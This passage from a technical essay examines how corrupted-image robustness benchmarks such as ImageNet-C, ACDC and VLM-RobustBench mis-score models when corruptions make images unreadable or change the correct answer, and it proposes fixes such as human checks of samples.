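| Night | 59.2% | 67.1% | 7.9 points |
| Rain | 73.5% | 75.0% | 1.5 points |
| Snow | 70.5% | 72.0% | 1.5 points |

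Unreadable regions matter most at night and least in rain and snow. The gain includes credit for declaring these regions invalid, so it differs from the effect of deleting them. Models also have difficulty identifying these regions on their own. When Sakaridis and colleagues replaced the mask with the networks' own confidence, most scores fell slightly.

Small objects were segmented poorly in ACDC's fog images. The IoU for people was 53.5% in fog, compared with 67.4% at night, 70.8% in rain and 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that the cause is a combination of low contrast and the few pixels that distant people occupy. However, the images for each condition show different scenes, so some of the gap may come from differences in how far away the people were.

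*SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong correlation between segmentation models' results in real and artificial bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines the same relationship but leaves the comparison of different severity levels to later work. A correlation across models shows that the two tests rank them similarly, but it doesn't show that the labels for the artificially corrupted images are sound, because the rankings can agree even if both tests contain many regions that nobody can recognize.

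Applying the first stage of ACDC's annotation process to COCO-C or Cityscapes-C would check their labels directly, but no one appears to have done this. The check would be more precise than in ACDC because the clean picture shows the same instant as the corrupted one, including the same pedestrians. The obstacle is the labour required, since annotating one ACDC picture took 3.3 hours on average. At that rate, the 37,500 corrupted versions of the 500 Cityscapes validation pictures would take about 124,000 hours. Asking people only whether they can still find each labelled object would be far quicker, and would be enough to identify the boxes whose objects are no longer visible.

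## Questions about corrupted images

In visual question answering, an altered image only has to keep the evidence needed to answer the question. Converting an image to greyscale keeps the evidence for "How many dogs are there?" but removes it for "What colour is the car?".

### How the question decides what must survive

The table shows what four alterations do to five kinds of question about ordinary photographs.

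| Question | Greyscale | Colour inversion | Horizontal flip | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the car? | Evidence lost | Answer changed | Harmless | Harmless |
| Is the bus on the left or the right? | Harmless | Harmless | Answer changed | Harmless |
| What does the sign say? | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless, but slower to read | Evidence lost |
| How many dogs are there? | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Evidence lost if the dogs are small or overlap |
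| What animal is this? | Usually harmless | Usually harmless | Harmless | Evidence lost for breeds sooner than for broad classes |

Colour inversion replaces every colour value with its opposite, so a red car turns cyan. A model that answers "cyan" when asked the car's colour is correct. The inverted picture is still a valid test item for counting cars.

Some questions are about what a corruption changes. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) collected 3,217 multiple-choice questions for *MMBench*, which tests 20 abilities. One ability is judging whether a picture is blurry, bright or dark, and another is recognising the scene, including whether the day is sunny or rainy. Blurring a picture changes the right answer to some questions about image quality, and adding artificial rain changes the right answer to some questions about the scene.

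Lost evidence can also make a different option correct. One MMBench question is whether the candies in two jars are the same colour, with the options "Same", "Not the same" and "Can't judge". The right answer is "Not the same", but it may become "Can't judge" when the image is converted to greyscale. A benchmark that keeps the original answer would then mark "Can't judge" wrong.

Benchmark makers often assume that corrupting an image doesn't change the correct answer to a question about it. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) describes its corruptions as "preserving the underlying task semantics", although they include geometric distortion and the removal of the entire image.

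### VLM-RobustBench and its fixed answers

*VLM-RobustBench*, published in March 2026, applies its 49 alterations to MMBench and to MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, university-level questions with ten options each. It uses 42 of the alterations at three strengths and the other seven, such as flips and greyscale, at only one, which makes 133 settings. The question and the expected answer stay the same in every setting.

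The paper tests 11 models with openly available weights. Its main results average over nine of them and leave out two that reason at length before answering. These are some of the drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Alteration | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, lowest strength | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
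| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |

By comparison, strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen models' MMBench scores by only 0.3 points. The paper concludes that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile," meaning that they handle noise and compression but fail when an alteration changes the spatial layout of the image.

### Which answers a flip changes

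That conclusion depends partly on questions whose answers the alteration may have changed, and the paper does not describe removing them. Rosenfeld and colleagues did separate orientation-dependent questions from the rest when they tested small shifts and rotations.

A horizontal flip reverses the answers to several of *MMBench*'s development questions. One asks which side of the road a red double-decker bus is on, "from the perspective of the image viewer". The bus is on the right in the original image, so a model that sees the mirrored image and answers "left" is correct but marked wrong. Another question asks which side of a classroom the door is on, and a third asks whether more particles in a diagram crossed a membrane to the right or to the left.

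The number of questions whose answers change when the image is flipped is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated from the categories. Each of the 20 abilities has at least 125 questions. Two of them, object localisation and spatial relationship, concern position, and together they make up at least 7.8% of MMBench. If a flip changed the answers to 7.8% of the questions, the models, whose clean accuracy averages 88%, would lose about 6 to 7 points even if they read mirrored images as well as normal ones. This is close to the measured loss of 6.9 points.

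This match may be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues define object localisation to include counting, which a flip doesn't affect, while the bus and the door belong to a different category, physical relation. At least 29 further questions ask whether "the first image" or "the second image" is brighter or more colourful, and a flip swaps the two if they are side by side. Changed answers could explain much of the drop, but we can't tell how much from the published averages.

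The vertical flip is better evidence of a real weakness than the horizontal flip. It leaves left and right in place, so it probably changes the correct answer to fewer questions, yet it lowers accuracy more. Models may be bad at upside-down scenes and text.

Colour inversion lowers the score by 10.1 points. Changed colour names probably account for about a third of this drop, because swapping channels also changes colour answers, for example from red to blue, but lowers the score by only 3.2 points. Inversion also reverses light and dark, which changes the answers to at least 17 development questions about which picture is brighter. These would account for another one or two points. The remaining half or so would come from other causes, such as difficulty with pictures that look like photographic negatives.

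The differences between models are also consistent with some errors being unavoidable. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B makes 56% to 65% as many errors as the reference model, Gemma-3-12B, in each of the nine groups of graded alterations. For the seven on-off alterations, it makes 71% as many. Questions with outdated answers would narrow the gap between the models because every model that reads the picture correctly gets them wrong, but a weakness that all the models share would have the same effect.

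Checking each altered item can remove many of them. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) used a program to generate 3,891 distortions of tables, then had a language model check whether each table had kept its meaning. The model rejected 69.3%. A second check, for whether the distortion affected how one works out the answer, left 640 tables for people to validate. This rate is weak evidence about flipped images because it comes from tables, but it shows that benchmark makers cannot assume an alteration preserves the answer.

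### Glass blur and enlargement

The glass blur result best supports the paper's conclusion. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the picture, without changing colours or swapping left and right. If the losses came from small print becoming unreadable, stronger blur should do more harm, but the Qwen models lose 7.0 points at the lowest strength, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the highest.

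The paper lists only one setting for glass blur, the width of the smoothing. If the pixel swapping is the same at all three strengths, images at the highest strength contain no information that those at the lowest lack, because smoothing cannot add any. In that case, the models could have avoided losing at least 3 of the 7 points they lost at the lowest strength. Perhaps the extra smoothing helps the models by hiding the scrambled pixels.

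The largest drops, 26 to 34 points on MMBench, come from "upsample" at its highest strength. This alteration enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so the effect on the label depends on what the software does next. If it crops the result to the original size, a factor of 6 leaves one thirty-sixth of the scene, and many questions can no longer be answered from the picture. If it keeps the whole enlarged picture, the labels still hold and the drop is due to the model.

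In response to the objection that severe alterations destroy the picture, the paper points out that mild ones can do as much damage. This is a good reply for glass blur, but it doesn't help with flips, which leave every pixel intact and can still reverse the correct answer.

### The no-image baseline

A model can answer some questions without seeing the picture, by using the wording and general knowledge. VLM-RobustBench measures this by removing the image. The difference is called the visual gain:

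visual gain = accuracy on clean pictures − accuracy without pictures.

On average it is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The models therefore get about 41% of the MMBench questions right without any picture.

Part of this is luck. According to OpenCompass' *MMBench* page, the English development set has 1,164 questions, while VLM-RobustBench draws its sample of 869 from 4,329 items. The larger number probably includes each question once for every order of its answer options, because MMBench's standard procedure rotates the options and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Random guessing would then get an average of one item right per question, or 27% of all items. The remaining 14 points must come from the text, even though Liu and colleagues had used language models to find questions that need no picture and removed the unsuitable ones.

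The paper divides the accuracy lost to an alteration by the visual gain and calls the result the relative corruption error (RCE):

RCE = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered pictures) ÷ visual gain × 100%.

This measure differs from ImageNet-C's relative CE, which compares a model with AlexNet. *ChEF* (2023) had used a similar idea but measured accuracy above random guessing. The no-image baseline is stricter because it also subtracts what the model can infer from the question alone.

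At 100%, the model scores the same with the altered picture as with no picture, and above 100% it scores lower. The figure exceeded 100% twice, both times with Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro. The model scored 31.5% with clean pictures and 24.4% without pictures, a visual gain of 7.1 points. Strong enlargement and strong elastic transformation each lowered its score by 7.4 points. The paper calls these corruptions "truly adversarial", but the excess of 0.3 points amounts to one or two questions.

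Changed answers can also push the RCE above 100%. Suppose every question in a test is about whether something is on the left or the right. A model scores 90% with clean pictures and 50% without any pictures, so its visual gain is 40 points. Mirroring the pictures swaps the correct answers, so if the model handles mirrored pictures equally well, it scores only 10% against the old answers. Its score drops by 80 points and the RCE is 80 ÷ 40, or 200%, even though the model still answers 90% of the questions correctly.

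Dividing the drops by the visual gain also changes the comparison between MMMU-Pro and MMBench. A horizontal flip removes 30% of the average visual gain on MMMU-Pro (3.6 of 11.9 points) but only 15% on MMBench (6.9 of 46.7). The paper uses the raw drops, which are smaller on MMMU-Pro, to conclude that spatial changes harm perception more than reasoning.

For yes-or-no questions, a model's baseline score without the picture can come from always giving the same answer rather than from knowledge. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models answered "no" to every question when they had no picture, and they were right half of the time. With only parts of the picture blacked out, LLaVA still scored 88% at one setting and 78% at a stronger one.

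### Keeping the questions that corruption affects

Many questions in a general test set are of little use for measuring robustness, because models give the same answer however degraded the image is. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces BENCH-C, which is built from questions that models answer differently when the image is corrupted. Sui, Li and colleagues started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMBench, and applied 19 corruptions at five severity levels.

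Three small models answered every version. For each question and corruption, the researchers measured how much a model's five answers varied:

G = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the squared shares of each answer),

where K is the number of options. If the model always gives the same answer, G is 0. If it answers A three times and B twice on a question with four options, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and G is 4/3 × (1 − 0.52), or 0.64.

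They first discarded every question on which at least one of the three models never varied, leaving 1,750. They then ranked these by average variation and by how much each differed in content from those already chosen, and kept the 849 with above-average scores. The resulting set has a larger share of questions about web pages, maps and charts than the original pool, and a smaller share about driving and general impressions.

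The measure does not depend on whether an answer is right. A question that a model gets wrong in the same way at every level has a G of 0, so the procedure does not simply select hard or mislabelled questions. Sui and colleagues argue that stable questions may be visually simple, answerable from the text or unaffected by the corruptions, and so reveal little about robustness.

But a question also gets a high score if its evidence disappears partway through the series. For example, a small place name on a map may be legible at levels 1 and 2 but gone from level 3 on. A model reads the name correctly twice and then guesses, and this variation raises the question's score. A question about a photograph of a large red bus, which stays recognisable at every level, is left out. The selection therefore probably favours questions that are unreadable at the higher levels, especially since maps, charts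 and web pages depend on small print.

Sui and colleagues do not report testing whether people can still answer the selected questions. They did check that the selection does not depend on one model. When they left out any one of the three models and kept the pool of 1,750 fixed, at least 705 of the 849 questions remained. This check does not show whether the images are readable, because missing visual evidence would affect all three models. Sui and colleagues describe the set as a tool for diagnosing failures and warn against using it to estimate how common failures are.

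### Why mild corruption can raise accuracy

Each of the 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested lost accuracy on average, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points, but accuracy rose under some mild corruptions. Corruptions correct some answers and spoil others, as do the small shifts that Wani and colleagues tested. Over all corruptions, 4.8% of answers went from wrong to right and 12.0% from right to wrong. A mild corruption can correct nearly as many answers as it spoils, or more.

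A model's accuracy can rise on corrupted images even though the corruption has made them harder to interpret. Suppose a model answers half of a set of four-option questions correctly, and a slight blur changes 4% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, mainly those it was unsure of. The changed right answers lower accuracy by 2 percentage points. If the changed wrong answers move at random to one of the other three options, a third of them become right, which adds 2.5 points. Accuracy therefore rises by half a point.

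In VLM-RobustBench, alterations such as light noise raised MMBench scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the paper treats these gains as possible random variation.

To look behind the accuracy, Sui and colleagues compare the model's confidence in its answer with whether the answer is right. They define the mismatch as

C = |1 − confidence| for a right answer, and C = confidence for a wrong one.

If a model's confidence in a right answer falls from 90% to 50%, C rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but accuracy does not change. The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) is the fall in C, minus a penalty if the model becomes more wrong but more certain, or improves but becomes less certain. In this example, the RAS is −0.4.

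The score works well as long as the picture is readable. If the corruption removes the evidence, the best a model can do is spread its confidence evenly, at 25% for each of four options. For a model that was right with 90% confidence before the corruption, C rises to 0.25 if its first choice is now wrong, giving an RAS of −0.15. If its first choice happens to be right, C rises to 0.75 and the RAS is −0.65. Justified uncertainty is therefore scored as damage, and the penalty is larger when the guess is correct.

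The same effect may explain a result that Sui and colleagues call counterintuitive. As corruption gets stronger, the RAS improves on questions the model originally got wrong. When corruption hides the evidence, a model that was confidently wrong becomes less confident, which lowers C even though the image has given it no new information.

### Credit for declining to answer

A model that cannot see the evidence should be able to say so, and researchers have scored such replies in different ways. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested three older models, GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on corrupted pictures. When the corruption was severe, the models sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers counted these refusals as neither right nor wrong. *HumaniBench* (2025) instructs models to reply "Uncertain" if an alteration hides critical evidence.

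*Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) reports that models that could reject corrupted pictures were almost always right about the ones they accepted. This is encouraging, but accuracy on accepted pictures alone is easy to inflate. A model that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 19 right scores 95%, even if people could have answered 80 of them. To distinguish justified rejections from unnecessary ones, the benchmark needs labels showing which pictures still permit an answer.

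*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) uses human annotators to determine the correct response to every item. Each item begins with a video, a sound and a text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and a question that requires recognising it. The researchers then replace one, two or all three of the video, sound and text with material about something else. Two annotators identify the subject of each and decide whether one answer has more support than the others. If none does, the correct response is to decline to answer. A third annotator settles disagreements.

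The annotators judged that declining was right for about 98% of the items with all three parts replaced, and for at most 4% of those with two replaced. The benchmark compares these rates with the model's own:

calibration error = average of |model's rate of declining − people's rate|,

taken over zero, one, two and three replaced parts. If people almost never declined when at most one part had changed, a model that always answers would have an error of about 25 points. The best model, Gemini 2.5, had an error of up to 15.8 when it answered without reasoning first. Asking a model to reason step by step could make it less cautious: on the items with all three parts replaced, Gemini 2.0's score fell from 81% to 51%.

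These items test conflicting evidence, but blur and noise remove evidence. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) is closer to that problem. It sorts 926 unanswerable questions about pictures by why they can't be answered, and a question can have more than one cause. In 52% the relevant detail is too small or too low in resolution, in 44% something hides it, and in 11% the text is unreadable. A model, Qwen3.6-27B, assigned these causes, so they do not show what people could have made out.

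No benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs appears to have had people judge, for each question, whether the degraded picture still permits an answer. The ACDC street scenes, which include masks of unreadable regions, come closest in method. For VLM-RobustBench, the most urgent part of such a check would be to mark every answer changed by its seven on-off alterations. Its sample of 869 items probably contains about 650 different questions, which makes some 4,550 combinations of question and alteration. At ten seconds each, one person could check them all in about 13 hours. Judging the 126 graded settings in the same way would take about 230 hours.

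## How invalid items change scores and rankings

The effect of unreadable items on a benchmark score depends on how many there are and how models answer them. Suppose people cannot read a share u of the items. Let a be a model's accuracy on the readable items, and g the share of unreadable items on which its answer matches the copied label. Its measured accuracy is

A = (1 − u) × a + u × g.

For example, a corruption might make 30% of the pictures unreadable. If model P scores 80% on clean pictures, 80% on the readable corrupted ones, and matches the label on 5% of the unreadable ones, its measured accuracy under corruption is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 5%, or 57.5%. That is 22.5 percentage points below its clean score, although its accuracy on the pictures people can read did not fall.

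### When the weaker model ranks first

Model Q scores 76% on the readable pictures and 20% on the unreadable ones. Its measured accuracy is 59.2%, so it ranks ahead of P even though P is more accurate on the readable pictures. The models tie when 21% of the pictures are unreadable, and Q leads when the share is higher.

Models can differ this much on unreadable pictures because some make better use of background cues or of signal that people miss. Shen and colleagues found a similar crossover with uniform noise when they compared two sizes of the vision transformer DeiT. The larger model was more accurate up to a Δv of about 0.8, where human accuracy starts to fall quickly. Beyond that point, it was much less accurate than the smaller one, so a test with mostly heavy noise could rank the smaller model first.

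Items whose correct answer changes when the image is altered can also reverse a ranking. A model that reads the altered image correctly is always marked wrong on these items because they are scored against the original label, while a model that relies on traces of the original image is sometimes marked right.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

ImageNet-C's corruption error (CE) divides a model's error by AlexNet's. Suppose 30% of the pictures are unreadable and both models get them all wrong. If the model's error on the readable pictures is 20% and AlexNet's is 60%, the CE should be 33%. But the measured errors are 0.7 × 20% + 30% = 44% and 0.7 × 60% + 30% = 72%, which gives a CE of 61%. The unreadable pictures add the same amount to both errors, which moves the ratio towards 100%. A constant share of wrong labels has the same effect.

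Unreadable items can also raise the relative CE of a more accurate network, because it has more correct answers to lose.

This weakens the evidence for Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion that robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by about 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 45.1, a relative CE of 104%. Suppose that 20% of these pictures were unreadable and neither network got any of them right. Those pictures would account for a fifth of each network's clean accuracy, or 15.2 points of ResNet-50's rise and 11.3 points of AlexNet's. The remaining 31.8 and 33.8 points give a relative CE of 94%, so ResNet-50 would be slightly more robust than AlexNet instead of slightly less. The 20% is invented, since nobody has measured the real share, but about 10% would make the two networks equal.

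In their tests of person detectors, Vinaykumar and Kamasani divide each model's loss by its own clean score:

relative drop = (clean score − corrupted score) ÷ clean score.

If 30% of the items are unreadable and a model loses accuracy only on those items, its relative drop is 30% whether its clean score was 80% or 60%. Using the relative drop removes the bias against better models, but the drop still includes the accuracy lost on unreadable items.

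### What an average over five levels hides

ImageNet-C combines five severity levels into one score for each corruption. In this example, the unreadable share grows with the level, while P and Q keep the same accuracies on readable and unreadable pictures as before:

| Level | Unreadable pictures | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
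| 4 | 20% | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| Average | 15% | 68.8% | 67.6% |

Model P leads on average and at the first four levels, but Q leads by 5.5 points at level 5. P's average is about 11 points below its clean accuracy, and two thirds of that loss comes from level 5. A model that lost 11 points at every level of a corruption that left the images readable would have the same average loss. The average alone therefore cannot show whether a model is weak or the images are unreadable.

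### Comparing the same pictures

Deleting the unreadable photographs introduces another error if the remaining ones are easier than average. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 photographs show large objects and 300 show small ones. A model gets 90% of the large objects and 60% of the small ones right, so its clean accuracy is 81%. Fog then hides all the small objects, and the model gets 81% of the large ones right. If the unreadable photographs are deleted, its accuracy in fog is also 81%, so the fog appears to have no effect even though accuracy on large objects fell from 90% to 81%.

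The model correctly classified 81% of the 700 photographs that were still readable in fog, and 90% of the same photographs when they were clean, so fog lowered its accuracy by nine points. Comparing the 81% with the clean accuracy for all 1,000 photographs hides this drop. Each corruption level needs its own clean baseline, calculated from the photographs that are still readable at that level.

### Papers that report only level 5

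Researchers often report only level 5 results in work on test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the pictures it is classifying without seeing their labels. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses average error at level 5 as its measure for image classification and compares more than 20 methods on CIFAR-10-C this way. It also warns that this protocol applies worst-case damage to every picture in the stream, so the results are a poor guide to how well a method adapts in general.

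The focus on level 5, the strongest corruption level, goes back at least five years. *SITA* (2021) reports level 5 in its main text, as other recent work had done, and puts the other levels in an appendix. *AETTA* (2024) calls ImageNet-C and its CIFAR counterparts the most widely used benchmarks for test-time adaptation, and uses level 5. *MITA* (2024) applies mean corruption error, which was designed to cover all five levels, to level 5 alone. *Exploring Structured Semantic Priors Underlying Diffusion Score for Test-time Adaptation* (2025) uses level 5 for segmentation as well as classification. *Tempora* (2026) compares nine adaptation methods at this level, and three papers from September 2026 use it as their standard setting: *WISE-ATTA* (2026), *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) and *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation* (2026).

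Some papers add milder conditions. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) includes a test in which severity changes gradually, and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses a benchmark that varies severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.

Testing only at level 5 makes adaptation look more useful than it is on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and level in CIFAR-10-C. One of them, TENT, adjusts a small part of the network to make its answers more confident:

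| Level | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with TENT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.9% | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 81.3% | 89.1% | 7.8 points |
| 3 | 74.9% | 87.6% | 12.6 points |
| 4 | 67.6% | 84.8% | 17.2 points |
| 5 | 56.5% | 81.4% | 24.9 points |

The gain at level 5 is almost twice the average of 13.3 points. Each method also lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 combinations, all at levels 1 to 3, so testing only level 5 would have missed these drops.

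Unreadable pictures can affect the adaptation itself, because the model learns from them. TENT trains the network to give a confident answer even when a picture no longer supports one. EATA skips pictures on which the network is very uncertain. A difference in score between two such methods at level 5 may therefore partly reflect how they handle unreadable pictures.

The adapted models' accuracy also limits how many CIFAR-10-C pictures can have no signal left to identify their class. In the survey's comparison, the best method has an average error of 12.6% at level 5. If models guess correctly one time in ten when no signal remains, at most 12.6% ÷ 0.9, or 14%, of the pictures can lack any signal. The share that people can't recognize may be higher. This limit does not apply to full-size ImageNet-C, which has stronger settings and 1,000 classes.

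### Why SwordBench leaves out level 5

*SwordBench*, published in May 2026, makes the opposite choice and drops level 5 because the damage often hides the object and makes classification "impractical". The benchmark tests whether changing a model's internal representation can undo the effect of a corruption. Its score is the share of the lost accuracy that remains lost:

(clean accuracy − accuracy after the change) ÷ (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy).

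A method that recovers all the lost accuracy scores 0, but this is impossible when some pictures are unreadable. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and 30% of the pictures contain no usable signal, a perfect method can raise it only to 0.7 × 90%, or 63%. The best possible score would then be 27 ÷ 40, or about 0.68. The test was still hard without level 5. When the benchmark tested SigLIP on shot noise, even the best method left 93% of the lost accuracy unrecovered.

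Still, removing a whole level is crude and may have dropped many readable pictures. *SwordBench* based the decision on how example pictures looked and how far CLIP's accuracy fell, not on a test with people. In tests by Hu and colleagues, people could still spot a car at level 5 of Gaussian noise, and *SwordBench*'s ten classes, such as pizza, church and goldfish, are also easy to tell apart.

### Reasons to keep the hard levels

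Good models can perform almost equally well on mild corruptions because the images are too easy. In the tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, the three adaptation methods were within 0.5 points of each other at level 1 but differed by up to 1.9 points at level 5.

Unreadable pictures also leave the order of models unchanged if g is the same for all of them. The difference between two models is then

A₁ − A₂ = (1 − u) × (a₁ − a₂).

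If 30% of the pictures are unreadable, a true lead of 4 points shrinks to 2.8, and a researcher would need about twice as many pictures to detect the smaller lead. This matters little with 50,000 pictures per level but a lot with a few hundred.

This argument works only within one corruption and level. Suppose model R scores 90% on readable fog pictures and 60% on noise, while model S scores 75% and 73%. R leads by 75% to 74% on average. If fog makes 40% of its pictures unreadable and both models get all of those wrong, their fog scores fall to 54% and 45%. S now leads by 59% to 57%, even though g is zero for both models, because the unreadable pictures reduce the weight of fog, the corruption on which R outscores S.

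### Six repairs

The main ways to deal with invalid items differ in cost and in what they fix:

| Repair | Extra human work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut each corruption at the human-tolerated range | One experiment for each group of similar corruptions | Some pictures within the range may still be unreadable |
| Report each level separately | None | Unreadable pictures still count |
| Divide by human accuracy | One experiment for each group of similar corruptions | Cannot correct the order of models |
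| Accept several labels | None for ImageNet, where the labels exist | The labels describe the clean picture |
| Allow "cannot tell" | None, or a check of every picture | Can reward a model for being too cautious |
| Check a sample and correct the estimate | Hundreds of checks for each corruption and level | Leaves some uncertainty |

Limiting a benchmark to the range of corruption that people tolerate doesn't necessarily make it too easy. None of the models that Hu and colleagues tested met the study's requirements within that range at 95% confidence. Human data can also be reused for similar corruptions. Shen and colleagues report that checking whether two corruptions look alike takes about five minutes, compared with 5.55 hours for a full experiment. The limit excludes images that a model could read but people could not, so it suits a benchmark that uses people as its standard.

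Dividing a model's accuracy by human accuracy gives a fairer measure of that model alone. Suppose people score 95% on readable pictures and guess among 16 classes on the other 30%, for an overall accuracy of 68.4%. Model P's 57.5% is 84% of that, the same proportion as on readable pictures alone. But dividing every model's score by 68.4% leaves Q ahead of P. The ratio also becomes unstable where people are close to chance, since a model that scores 20% where people score 6% appears more than three times as good as they are. HMRI and MRSI avoid this instability by comparing areas under whole accuracy curves.

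A benchmark that allows "cannot tell" could give, say, 20% credit for that answer. If P gave it for all the unreadable pictures and no others, its score would rise to 62%. Q would gain nothing by declining, because it already gets 20% of those pictures right. P would therefore rank first again. In practice, P would also get credit for declining some readable pictures, unless people had marked which pictures are readable.

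Deleting every picture that all models get wrong takes no human work, but it would discard some of the best test items. It also would not change the order of the models' accuracies, because every model got those pictures wrong. Among the clean ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group missed, Guo found that 61% had a wrong label, but 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object.

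### Checking a sample

People can correct a score by checking only a sample of the pictures. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that take a phone photograph and search for pictures of the same thing, under 15 image alterations at three strengths. People then checked 750 pictures at the highest strength. Some alterations left only 10% of the objects identifiable, and the unidentifiable objects accounted for 89% of the drop in performance under those alterations. Others left 95% identifiable, so unidentifiable objects can explain little of the drop there.

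To apply this to ImageNet-C, draw 400 random pictures from one corruption at one level and ask people what each shows. Suppose they can read 280 of them. The estimated unreadable share is 30%, and the usual 95% confidence interval for a share p in a sample of n is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

In this example, that is 30% ± 4.5 points. If model P gets 224 of the 280 readable pictures right, its accuracy on them is 80% ± 4.7 points.

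The loss can be estimated more precisely than the accuracy because each picture has a clean version. Suppose P also got 224 of the clean versions right, with ten pictures changing from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The estimated loss is then zero, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.1 points (1.96 × √20 ÷ 280). The loss based on the original score was 22.5 points, so even a sample this small rules out most of that loss.

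An automatic filter can make the human checks go further. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to combine a small set of human answers with machine predictions for a much larger set. Suppose people call 120 of the 400 pictures unreadable, while a filter flags 140, including 106 of those 120. In the sample, the filter's estimate is 35%, which is 5 points too high. If it also flags 35% of all 50,000 pictures, the corrected estimate is 30%. The interval is

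± 1.96 × √(variance of the filter's errors ÷ 400 + variance of its answers ÷ 50,000).

With variances of 0.1175 and 0.2275, this gives 3.4 points instead of 4.5. Without the filter, people would have to check about 700 pictures to reach the same precision.

A poor filter can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adjusts how much weight the filter gets. A weight of 0 removes the filter's effect, and a weight of 1 gives the calculation above. In this example, a weight of about 0.7 narrows the interval to 3.1 points. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are biased.

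These intervals do not account for annotators' mistakes. Guo reports that one annotator found wrong labels on 41% of images sampled from the parts of ImageNet-Hard that do not come from ImageNet's validation set. Correcting for errors the annotator had missed raised the estimate to 57%. Vision-language models are a risky substitute for human annotators. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, the annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images, with an interval of 5% to 16%, while two such models found only 4%.

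Checking 400 images from each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity level 5 would take one annotator 100 hours, at one minute per image. Level 5 is the setting that test-time adaptation papers use most.
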